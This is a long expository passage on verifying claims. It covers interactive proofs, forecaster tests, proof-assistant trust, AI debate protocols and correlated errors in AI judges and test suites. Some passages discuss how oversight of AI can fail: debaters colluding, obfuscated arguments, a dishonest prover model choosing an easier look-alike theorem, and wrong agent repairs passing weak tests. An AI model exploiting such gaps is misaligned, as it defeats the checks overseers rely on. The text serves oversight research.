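Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, found that the amount of trusted data a verifier needs can depend on which side of a question the prover defends. Suppose a data source produces one of $k$ possible values. The verifier needs around $\sqrt k$ samples to check a claim that all the values are equally likely, even with a prover's help, but only a constant number to check a claim that the distribution is far from uniform.

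Their basic protocol closely resembles the proof that two graphs differ. The verifier tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to send the prover a real sample or a uniformly random value. The prover must say which it received. If the source is uniform, the two look the same and the prover can only guess.

For example, suppose the source uses only half of a million possible values, all equally often, and the prover knows which half. The prover answers "real" whenever the value belongs to that half. It then correctly identifies every real sample and half of the uniform ones, so it passes 75% of rounds on average. If the source were uniform, no prover could pass more than 50% on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 222 rounds bring both errors below 0.001, whether there are a million possible values or a trillion. Each round uses at most one trusted sample. Without a prover, the verifier would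 have to wait for repeated values, which would take thousands of samples for a million values and millions for a trillion.

When a claim is impractical to check, checking a weaker one may be enough. Testing whether strings of 100 bits are uniformly distributed takes around $2^{50}$ samples. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) instead test whether any rule from a limited class, such as small decision trees, can detect a departure from uniformity. Around $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest departure that matters. A doctor looking for a simple pattern among patients with a disease may need only this weaker test. But passing it provides no evidence against patterns that only a more complicated rule would reveal.

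Data also limit what a classical verifier can learn about quantum systems. Mahadev's protocol checks a computation on an input that the verifier knows. Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, studied verifiers that receive copies of an unknown quantum state but can measure only one copy at a time. For many tasks, they proved that classical messages from an untrusted prover with better equipment cannot reduce the number of copies needed. One such task is telling a pure state from a completely random mixture, which takes around $\sqrt D$ copies in $D$ dimensions with or without the prover's messages. If the verifier and prover can exchange qubits, a constant number is enough.

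### Testing a forecaster

A forecaster announces the probability of rain each day, and a tester wants to know whether the forecaster understands the weather. One natural test is calibration, which requires that it rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does.

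The forecaster has to use random numbers. With a fixed rule, it might rain on exactly the days when the forecast was below 50%, and the forecasts would be badly wrong. In a later version of the strategy, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring forecasts, such as 40% and 41%, where the lower one has so far proved too low and the higher one too high. It then picks between them at random. Rain worsens the record of the lower forecast if that one was picked, and improves the record of the higher one if that was picked instead. A dry day does the reverse. With the right probabilities, the expected effects nearly cancel, provided the weather does not depend on the day's random choice. The hidden coins therefore help the impostor pass the test, whereas in an interactive proof they protect the verifier from the prover.

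Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration. His proof covers any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on the forecasts and the weather over a fixed number of days. Suppose that, whatever random process produces the weather, a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass with at least that probability, whatever weather occurs.

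The proof treats the test as a game between a forecaster, who wants to pass, and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. It has three steps:

1. Suppose Nature moves first and reveals its strategy. It may choose the weather at random, so its strategy is a random process $P$.
2. The forecaster can then announce the true probabilities under $P$. By assumption, it passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
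3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that, when both sides may randomise, the order in which they reveal their strategies makes no difference to the result that each can guarantee.

The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy $\sigma$ that works even if it has to commit first:

$$\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{w}\,\Pr_{\sigma}(\text{pass} \mid w) \;=\; \min_{P}\,\max_{f}\,\Pr_{P}(\text{pass} \mid f) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

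Here $w$ ranges over all weather sequences and $f$ over all ways of forecasting. The full proof needs extra care because a forecast can be any number between 0 and 1.

If the test passes true experts at least 95% of the time, an impostor can pass at least that often too. A pass therefore has a severity of at most 0.05 as evidence that the forecaster knows anything. Interactive proofs avoid this problem because a prover with a false claim may have no answers that are likely to convince the verifier. In forecasting, every possible sequence of weather is one that some expert could have predicted, and because the test must pass all of those experts, an impostor has many experts to imitate.

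### How a tester can catch an impostor

A tester can escape Sandroni's result by giving up one of its assumptions, such as the requirement that the test work for every possible process. Suppose the tester knows that rain falls independently each day with the same unknown probability. The forecaster must name that probability in advance, and passes if it is within four percentage points of the share of rainy days over the next 1,000 days. Someone who knows the true probability passes about 99% of the time, but no guessing strategy can guarantee more than about an 8% chance of passing. This is because if the true probability were drawn uniformly at random, every number of rainy days from 0 to 1,000 would be equally likely, and any guess would cover at most 81 of those 1,001 numbers.

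The minimax argument fails here because Nature can no longer mix processes freely. If a coin toss decides between a climate where it always rains and one where it never does, the resulting weather is not independent from day to day, so the test need not pass an expert who knows that mixture. Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues extended the idea in 2010 to a broad range of processes that an observer could learn from data. The tester must trust the assumption about the process, much as the buyer of a model must trust that its samples are independent draws from the right population.

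Another option is to remove the fixed time limit. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that if experts must submit a complete theory of all future weather at the start, there is a test that passes the true theory and that no impostor can be sure of passing. The test may need an unlimited amount of data, so a tester with a deadline can't rely on it.

Limits on computing power are a third escape. The minimax theorem shows that a successful strategy exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute it quickly. Lance Fortnow and Vohra used this gap in 2009 to construct tests that an impostor could pass only by solving very hard problems. In a simplified example based on factoring, the test checks whether the rainy and dry days of one period spell out a large number in binary and those of the next period spell out its prime factors. If they do, the test fails any forecaster who gave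 the second sequence a probability below 1/20. True experts fail less than 5% of the time, because a sequence to which they give a probability below 1/20 occurs that rarely. To pass reliably when the factors appear, an impostor would have to be able to find them in advance.

But limiting the forecaster's computing power protects the tester only when the true probabilities are too hard for the forecaster to compute. Kai-Min Chung, Edward Lui and Rafael Pass proved in 2013 that if a polynomial-time algorithm can work out each day's true probabilities from the weather so far, then a polynomial-time impostor can pass any polynomial-time test that reliably passes a forecaster who gives those probabilities. This result doesn't apply to the factoring example because, as far as anyone knows, no polynomial-time algorithm can work out the factors from the number.

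It is often more practical to compare two forecasters. In 2008, Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, provided that one of them is and that their forecasts differ enough. Start a score at 1, and each day multiply it by the probability that the impostor gave to the actual weather, divided by the probability that the true expert gave. If the true chance of rain is $p$ and the impostor says $q$, the expected multiplier is

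$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1.$$

The score is therefore a supermartingale, like the evidence value in the conference-schedule example, so by Ville's inequality the impostor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising it to 20. This bound holds for every process and every strategy, however much computing power the impostor has. But if neither forecaster understands the weather, the winner may just be less ignorant than the other.

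## When the statement checked is not the claim that matters

A soundness bound applies only to the exact statement the protocol tests. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether two samples are different compounds. An assistant draws each molecule as a graph, with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges, and an untrusted prover uses the graph protocol to show that the graphs are not isomorphic. If the assistant left a bond out of one drawing, the graphs can be non-isomorphic even though the compounds are the same. The prover then passes every round without cheating, because the statement about the graphs is true.

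### Two ways to accept a false claim

Call the intended claim $C$ and the formal statement $F$. When $C$ is false, the verifier can accept it either because $F$ is also false and the protocol makes a mistake, or because $F$ is true. Let $m$ be the probability that $F$ is true when $C$ is false, and let $s$ be the soundness error. Then

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid C \text{ false}) \;\le\; m + (1-m)\,s \;\le\; m + s.$$

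Suppose the assistant's mistakes make $m$ equal to 5%. Extra rounds of the graph protocol reduce only $s$:

| Rounds | Soundness error for $F$ | Chance of accepting a false $C$, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | $2^{-20}$ | 5.0001% |
| 40 | $2^{-40}$ | 5% plus less than one in a trillion |

After ten rounds, more repetition is almost pointless because it can lower the bound by at most $2^{-40}$, the remaining protocol error. If a second person checked the drawings and caught half of the mistakes, the bound would fall by 2.5 percentage points, about 27 billion times as much.

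The value of $s$ comes from a theorem and holds for every false $F$, but $m$ depends on how people turn claims into formal statements, so the best available estimate of it is usually an average from past cases. An opponent who can choose the case will look for one with a faulty drawing, where $m$ is 1. The claim about the compounds passes with a severity of at least $1-m-s$, but this bound is only as reliable as the estimate of $m$.

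### Programs that meet the wrong specification

Software engineers face the same problem when they prove that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain every number in the input. A program that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4 can meet it, because the specification doesn't forbid adding numbers. Someone could write a valid proof that the program meets the specification on every input, and a proof checker would accept it however often it ran. The specification should also require each number to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input.

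An ordinary test that expects 1, 2, 3 would expose the added number. Tests are therefore still useful alongside a proof, because their expected answers are a second, independent record of what the programmer wanted. People can also test the specification itself by checking whether it rules out wrong outputs, such as 1, 2, 3, 4.

Tests have a different weakness: they cover only some inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 still has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A fault in Java's standard binary search went unnoticed for nearly a decade because it appeared only with very long lists.

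In an experiment comparing the two kinds of evidence, two language models wrote programs for 342 small tasks, each with a specification and a set of tests. When a program passed its tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification. If those failed, the model had 50 more to prove that the program did not meet it.

| Model and benchmark | Programs | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Neither |
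|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 189 | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 189 | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 153 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 153 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The models produced proofs for only 66 of the 382 programs that passed their tests. This measures how well the models could prove things about their own programs, not how many programs were wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. The experiment also can't show whether the specifications capture what people want, because Amrollahi and colleagues define correctness as meeting them. The proof rates are already out of date. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Anthropic had produced a complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by September 2026.

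Amrollahi and colleagues also examined six real faults in widely used Python libraries. In each case the faulty code had passed the library's own tests, but a short specification distinguished it from the repaired version. One fault concerned derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. The specification required that every rearrangement the code accepts be a derangement. They acknowledge that code that rejects everything would also satisfy this specification, since they wrote each one to catch a single known fault. They chose the six from about twenty attempts and worked from the bug reports, so the cases show that a specification can express the missing requirement, but not that anyone would have thought of it in advance.

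Even a full proof of correctness covers only what its specification states. De Moura (2026, *Lean*) reported that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a data compression library, into the language Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026, shared on Hacker News by bumbledraven) describes two faults that survived such a proof. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct.

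### Trusting a proof assistant

Lean is a proof assistant, a program whose small core, the kernel, does the final check of each proof. If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof, so the soundness error is 0 and it needs no coin flips. A reader must still trust that the kernel has no bugs and that the theorem means what it seems to mean.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found a bug that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement. Kumar used it to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false proof also passed Nanoda, an independent checker, and that people have found similar bugs in many other proof assistants. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the fault was in Lean's code, not its underlying logic.

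As The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains, Kumar's proof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in Nanoda. Multiplying the two checkers' error rates would be a mistake, because a prover who knows both bugs can exploit both in one proof. A second checker still helps, because the prover then has to find a second bug.

Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug and advised people who might receive malicious proofs to update Nanoda too. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and describes several defences:

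- **Listing the axioms** reveals steps that the author left unproved and any extra assumptions.
- **Rechecking the stored proof** with a separate tool catches some bugs and simple tricks in the way Lean handled it the first time.
- **Comparator** is a tool for the riskiest cases. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that theorem.

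The July bug also got past comparator, which at the time relied on the official kernel. Developers are therefore writing more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena runs them on a shared set of tests, including proofs they should reject. Carneiro is going further in *Lean4Lean* by proving a checker correct within Lean. This work has already exposed one kernel bug.

None of these tools can check whether the theorem in the trusted file is the one people care about. A reader of Computational Complexity, responding to *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, judged that a mistake in the statement is more likely than a bug in Lean.

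A correct statement can also mislead people who know only its popular summary. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, establishes statements C and D of the official problem, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports. Those statements allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. A reader who hears only that the equations "can break down" could easily assume that the proof also covers a fluid with no outside force.

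The risk grows when the prover writes the formal statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, which the model translates into Lean and then proves. A dishonest model could choose an easier theorem that looks similar. For such a prover, $m$ could be close to 1, however reliable the kernel is. The remedy is for a person to write the statement, or at least to check its wording and every definition it uses. This usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

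### Auxiliary assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem described a version of this problem in the early twentieth century. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction also requires auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of the assumptions may be false. For example, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory because they had assumed they knew of every planet and so had left out the pull of Neptune.

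Duhem was mainly concerned with failed predictions. Checking a formal statement $F$ in place of the claim $C$ causes a corresponding problem when a test succeeds, because a proof of $F$ supports $C$ only if we also assume that $C$ is true whenever $F$ is.

Mayo's water example shows how much an unchecked assumption can matter. An average reading of 152 gave the claim "the mean is above 150" a severity of 0.98. But suppose the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high. If the true mean were 150, the readings would centre on 152 and half of all such averages would be below the observed one, so the real severity is 0.5. With 10,000 readings instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.1 degrees and the calculated severity rises to almost exactly 1, but the real severity is still 0.5.

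Mayo therefore requires separate checks of a statistical model's assumptions, even when the hypotheses under test cover every possibility within the model. The tester can put the thermometer in melting ice, where it should read 32 degrees. The chemist can compare the drawings with another record of the molecules, and the programmer can check that the sorting specification rejects wrong outputs. Each of these checks can fail even when the main test would pass.

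### Using human judgments as the standard

Some claims, such as that a contract is fair or that a scientific study has a serious flaw, depend on human judgment and have no satisfactory formal statement. Researchers have therefore designed protocols in which people's judgments define the right answer. The formal statement becomes "this procedure outputs yes when people answer all its questions", and the protocol checks that statement while asking people only a few of the questions.

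The methods for checking logical formulas don't carry over directly to human judgments. In the last step of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point, which it can do only because it knows the formula's structure. A person can say whether a clause is fair, but there is no formula for that judgment, so the verifier has no polynomial to evaluate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false in general when a computation can consult a black box such as a person's judgment.

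They avoid the problem by having two AI models compete, an idea that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In the simplest version, model A writes out every step of the procedure, including the answers it expects people to give. Model B points to one step that it says is wrong. The verifier checks only that step, asking a person if necessary. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step argument with one mistake, a random spot check had a soundness error of 0.999. If B points to the mistake, the soundness error falls to 0.

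The theorem for this version covers any procedure that takes $T$ steps. The honest model needs about $T\log T$ time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments is constant however large $T$ is. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) stresses that this extends oversight to computations the verifier could not feasibly do itself. But soundness now depends on an honest, capable opponent. If B misses the mistake or conspires with A, the false claim passes every time.

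Real people also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second protocol in which A predicts how often people would say yes. Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If B disputes the prediction, the verifier asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

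This protocol has a completeness error and a soundness error of at most 2/5 each. By Hoeffding's inequality, taking the majority result of 346 runs brings both below 0.001. The number of judgments is proportional to $K^2$, where $K$ limits how sensitive the result is. If every question's share of yes answers shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most $K$ points. The protocol needs far fewer judgments than the procedure has steps only if $K$ is small. Even with $K=1$, the verifier would need about 20 million judgments to settle one objection, using the constants in the written protocol. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, and a practical version would need much smaller constants.

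Debate has another weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest model may be able to quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent far too long to find. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a successor, prover–estimator debate. One model breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other gives a probability for each instead of finding the flaw. An honest model can then win using about as much computation as its opponent, provided the answer does not depend on very small changes in those probabilities.

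### Doing without the second model

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) return to a single prover, because two models may differ in ability and both may be dishonest. No single-prover protocol can work for every procedure that relies on human judgments. They credit this limit to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the answer can depend on any one of 10,000 judgments, the verifier may have to check them all.

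They therefore assume that the procedure is robust, which means that its result stays the same if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments change. Suppose the question is whether people would call most of 10,000 translated sentences accurate. If the true share is 40%, changing 5% of the judgments can raise it only to 45%, so the answer is still no. One version of their protocol works like this:

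1. The prover lists every question and the answer it expects people to give, then sends the verifier a short hash that fixes the whole list.
2. The prover shows, with a cryptographic argument, that the list behind the hash leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to people.

If the claimed result is false, robustness implies that more than 5% of the listed answers are wrong. The probability that forty random entries are all right is then below $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, and with 271 entries it is below one in a million. The numbers would be the same for ten million sentences. This version is only an argument, meaning that it is sound against computationally bounded provers, but another version is sound against every prover. When no question depends on earlier answers, that second version has a soundness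 error of $2^{-\sigma}$ with a number of judgments proportional to $\sigma/\varepsilon$.

Many important claims are not robust. Chen and colleagues' opening example is the claim that every passage of a legal contract is right, which a single bad clause makes false. They suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people about each clause and taking the majority. This protects against scattered human errors but not against a prover that concentrates its false answers on one clause. With 10,000 clauses and five answers for each, three false answers out of 50,000 can hide a bad clause. The procedure therefore tolerates only two changes, so $\varepsilon$ is 2/50,000 and the recommended sample of $2/\varepsilon$ entries is 50,000, the whole list. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

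They also consider sources of answers that behave like a low-degree polynomial, such as a suitably encoded database. The verifier then needs to consult the source only once, at a random point, for the same reason that sum-check works. Human judgment is not known to have this structure.

### If the judgments are wrong

All these theorems treat people's judgments as the truth. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, allow for a person who makes mistakes while carrying out a check. If most people would approve a harmful clause, the formal statement "people would approve it" is true, but the intended claim "it is harmless" is false. Asking a thousand people instead of ten gives a better estimate of what people think, but does not reduce this error. In a debate, if the result depends on even one step that people misjudge, the theorem guarantees that the model defending the wrong result can win.

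Robustness provides some protection against errors in people's answers. Suppose a procedure with fixed questions tolerates 5% wrong answers, and people are wrong about at most 2% of the questions. The verifier must then ensure that the prover's list differs from people's answers in at most 3% of entries. This requires checking 456 random entries instead of 271 for the same error of one in a million. If people are wrong about more than 5% of the questions, the theorem guarantees nothing about the truth, however many entries the verifier checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem a similar extension of debate to judgments that are wrong on a limited set of questions.

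These protocols also require someone to write down the procedure people would follow given enough time. When nobody knows how to do the task, there is no such procedure, so there is no formal statement to check. Chen and colleagues call this another open problem.

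## Measured pass rates and shared blind spots in checks of AI answers

Nobody has proved a soundness error for most of the checks people run on AI answers, such as test suites and verdicts from a second model. People can instead measure a false-pass rate, the share of false answers in a sample that pass the check. This rate is an average over the sample, whereas a soundness error bounds the chance of passing for every false answer. The gap between the two can become very large when someone repeats a check and multiplies the rates.

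### Ten checks and one blind spot

Suppose a check runs a program on fresh random inputs each time. One wrong program in ten lies in a blind spot, so it passes this kind of check every time. Each of the other wrong programs passes with probability 0.2. A wrong program picked at random therefore passes one check with probability

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28.$$

Someone who treats ten checks as independent would expect $0.28^{10}$ of the wrong programs to pass them all, which is about three in a million. The true share is

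$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^{10} \approx 0.1000001,$$

or 10%. The soundness error is 1, because an opponent can submit a program from the blind spot. Ten passes therefore guarantee a severity of 0.

| Checks passed | Predicted share of wrong programs that pass | True share | Share of those passes from the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 13.6% | 74% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 10.7% | 93% |
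| 5 | 0.17% | 10.03% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 10.00001% | 99.9999% |

The product rule fails here even if, for any particular program, the inputs in one check have no influence on those in the next. The rule needs an upper limit on the pass rate that holds for every wrong program, and 0.28 is only an average. Each check changes the mix of wrong programs that remain. After one check, 36% of the remaining wrong programs come from the blind spot, so 49% of them pass the second check, not 28%.

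### Why an average cannot be multiplied

The same problem arises in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority of their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the general mathematics. For each input $x$, they write $\theta(x)$ for the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. For checks of AI answers, we can let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a false answer $x$ passes one check. A random false answer then passes two checks with probability

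$$\mathrm{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over false answers and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, which measures how much $\theta$ differs between them. In the example, this is $0.0784 + 0.0576 = 0.136$. Multiplying gives the right result only if the variance is zero, meaning that practically every false answer is equally likely to pass. For $k$ checks, the convexity of the $k$th power gives

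$$\mathrm{E}[\theta^k] \ge (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^k.$$

If the checks are independent given the answer, multiplying the average pass rate by itself can therefore underestimate the error but never overestimate it. As $k$ grows, the left side approaches the share of false answers that always pass. The soundness error is the highest value of $\theta$, no matter how few answers reach it.

The inequality applies to repeated draws of the same kind of check. Two checks chosen to complement each other can do better, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs.

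Even a small variance can matter when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical populations, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and at most a tenth of the programmers fail on any given input. A majority vote of five programs cuts failures by a factor of about 100. If failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. If more than half the programmers would fail on some input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

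### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each worked alone from the same specification to write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more.

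Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

Some mistakes came from geometry that was easy to get wrong. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Students at both universities made the same errors, so keeping the students apart did not make their mistakes independent.

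Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million further inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

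The most common fault, found in many programs, was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through the points has a radius of 2.5. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.2. The fault appeared in all three languages.

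Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of the remaining programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on extreme inputs 72% did.

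Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs' errors were independent. When all five programs came from one model, voting gave only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the model made more difference than changing the language or the prompt.

### When models make the same mistakes

People often ask several models a question and trust the answer that most of them give. This works less well if the models tend to be wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

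| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same one.

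Using random choice as the baseline can overstate how closely models' errors are linked, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum. They also used a compression program to measure the similarity of patterns in the models' writing. Excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so less similar models shared fewer errors, but still more than chance would produce.

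When most models make the same mistake, a vote can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which one.

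A panel that mixes leading and open-weight models may provide more independent verdicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models as judges of which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. For pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model, the correlation was 0.07. But the open-weight models were less accurate, and the panel with the most independent evidence did not always have the most accurate majority.

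How much judges' errors overlap depends on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when leading models marked AI agents' work against lists of requirements, many errors were specific to one model. In research tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview often accepted partial reasoning or near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A second judge that errs differently could catch some of the first one's mistakes.

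But no rule based on agreement can catch an error that every judge makes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems where four models agreed on an answer that the benchmark marked wrong. Two of these answers were right but in a different format. The other four were real errors with a common cause. In one, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

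A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjustments for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Even test suites that people wrote for real software can have blind spots. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, studied the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, on which the leading agent had scored 78.8%. In one task, the program has to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password. Twenty-five repairs omitted the step that converts other values to text, and all passed. A numerical password exposed the error, which any number of additional text passwords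 would have missed.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code that a repair could affect but the existing tests did not reach. Second, a model wrote plausible but wrong repairs that passed the original tests. If any of these also passed the new tests, the researchers used them to generate more tests. They also loosened tests that rejected correct alternatives.

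Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 repairs that previously passed, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The agent that had ranked first dropped to fifth as its score fell to 62.2%. The method strengthened the tests for about half the tasks.

The resulting 19.8% is the share of passing repairs that were wrong, which differs from the false-pass rate, the share of wrong repairs that passed. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If those were all wrong, there were 6,143 wrong repairs, and the original tests passed 2,184 of them, or about 36%.

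The true rate could be higher than this estimate if the stronger tests still miss some wrong repairs, or lower if they reject some correct ones. Three language models voted on whether each generated repair was equivalent to the correct one, so mistakes that the models share could affect the new tests too.

The number of wrong repairs found also depends on how thorough the added tests are. Tests from an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), lowered the same top agent's score by only one percentage point, compared with 16.6 points for the newer tests. *UTBoost* reported that 15.7% of passing repairs (92 of 584) were wrong on the 26 SWE-Bench Verified tasks whose tests it had shown to be weak. In the smaller collection SWE-Bench Lite, the figure was 28.4% (170 of 599) on 23 such tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the meaning of a study's rate depends on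 which repairs it counts.

*TestJack* (2026) gives a useful standard for showing that a passing program is wrong. It calls for a "witness", a test of required behavior that the correct program passes and the submitted program fails. One witness is enough to overturn a pass, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is correct.

Some benchmarks do much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 repairs that had passed its tests and submitted them to a programming website with a fuller hidden test set, which rejected only four (1.85%). This was a favourable case for testing, since the tasks were short programming exercises and the original test suites were fairly thorough. The figure is the share of passes that were wrong, so the false-pass rate, meaning the share of wrong repairs that passed, could be higher.

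### One model questioning another

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, adapted the conversation in an interactive proof to language models. The procedure for a multiple-choice question goes like this:

1. A prover model chooses an answer and supports it with three to five smaller claims.
2. A verifier model accepts, rejects, or challenges the weakest claim.
3. The prover replies to a challenge, and may change its answer.
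4. The conversation continues until the verifier reaches a verdict, up to a limit of 12 verifier turns in the main experiments.

The researchers treat an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. They don't claim formal soundness, because the verifier chooses its challenges by judgment and nobody has bounded how often a false claim passes them.

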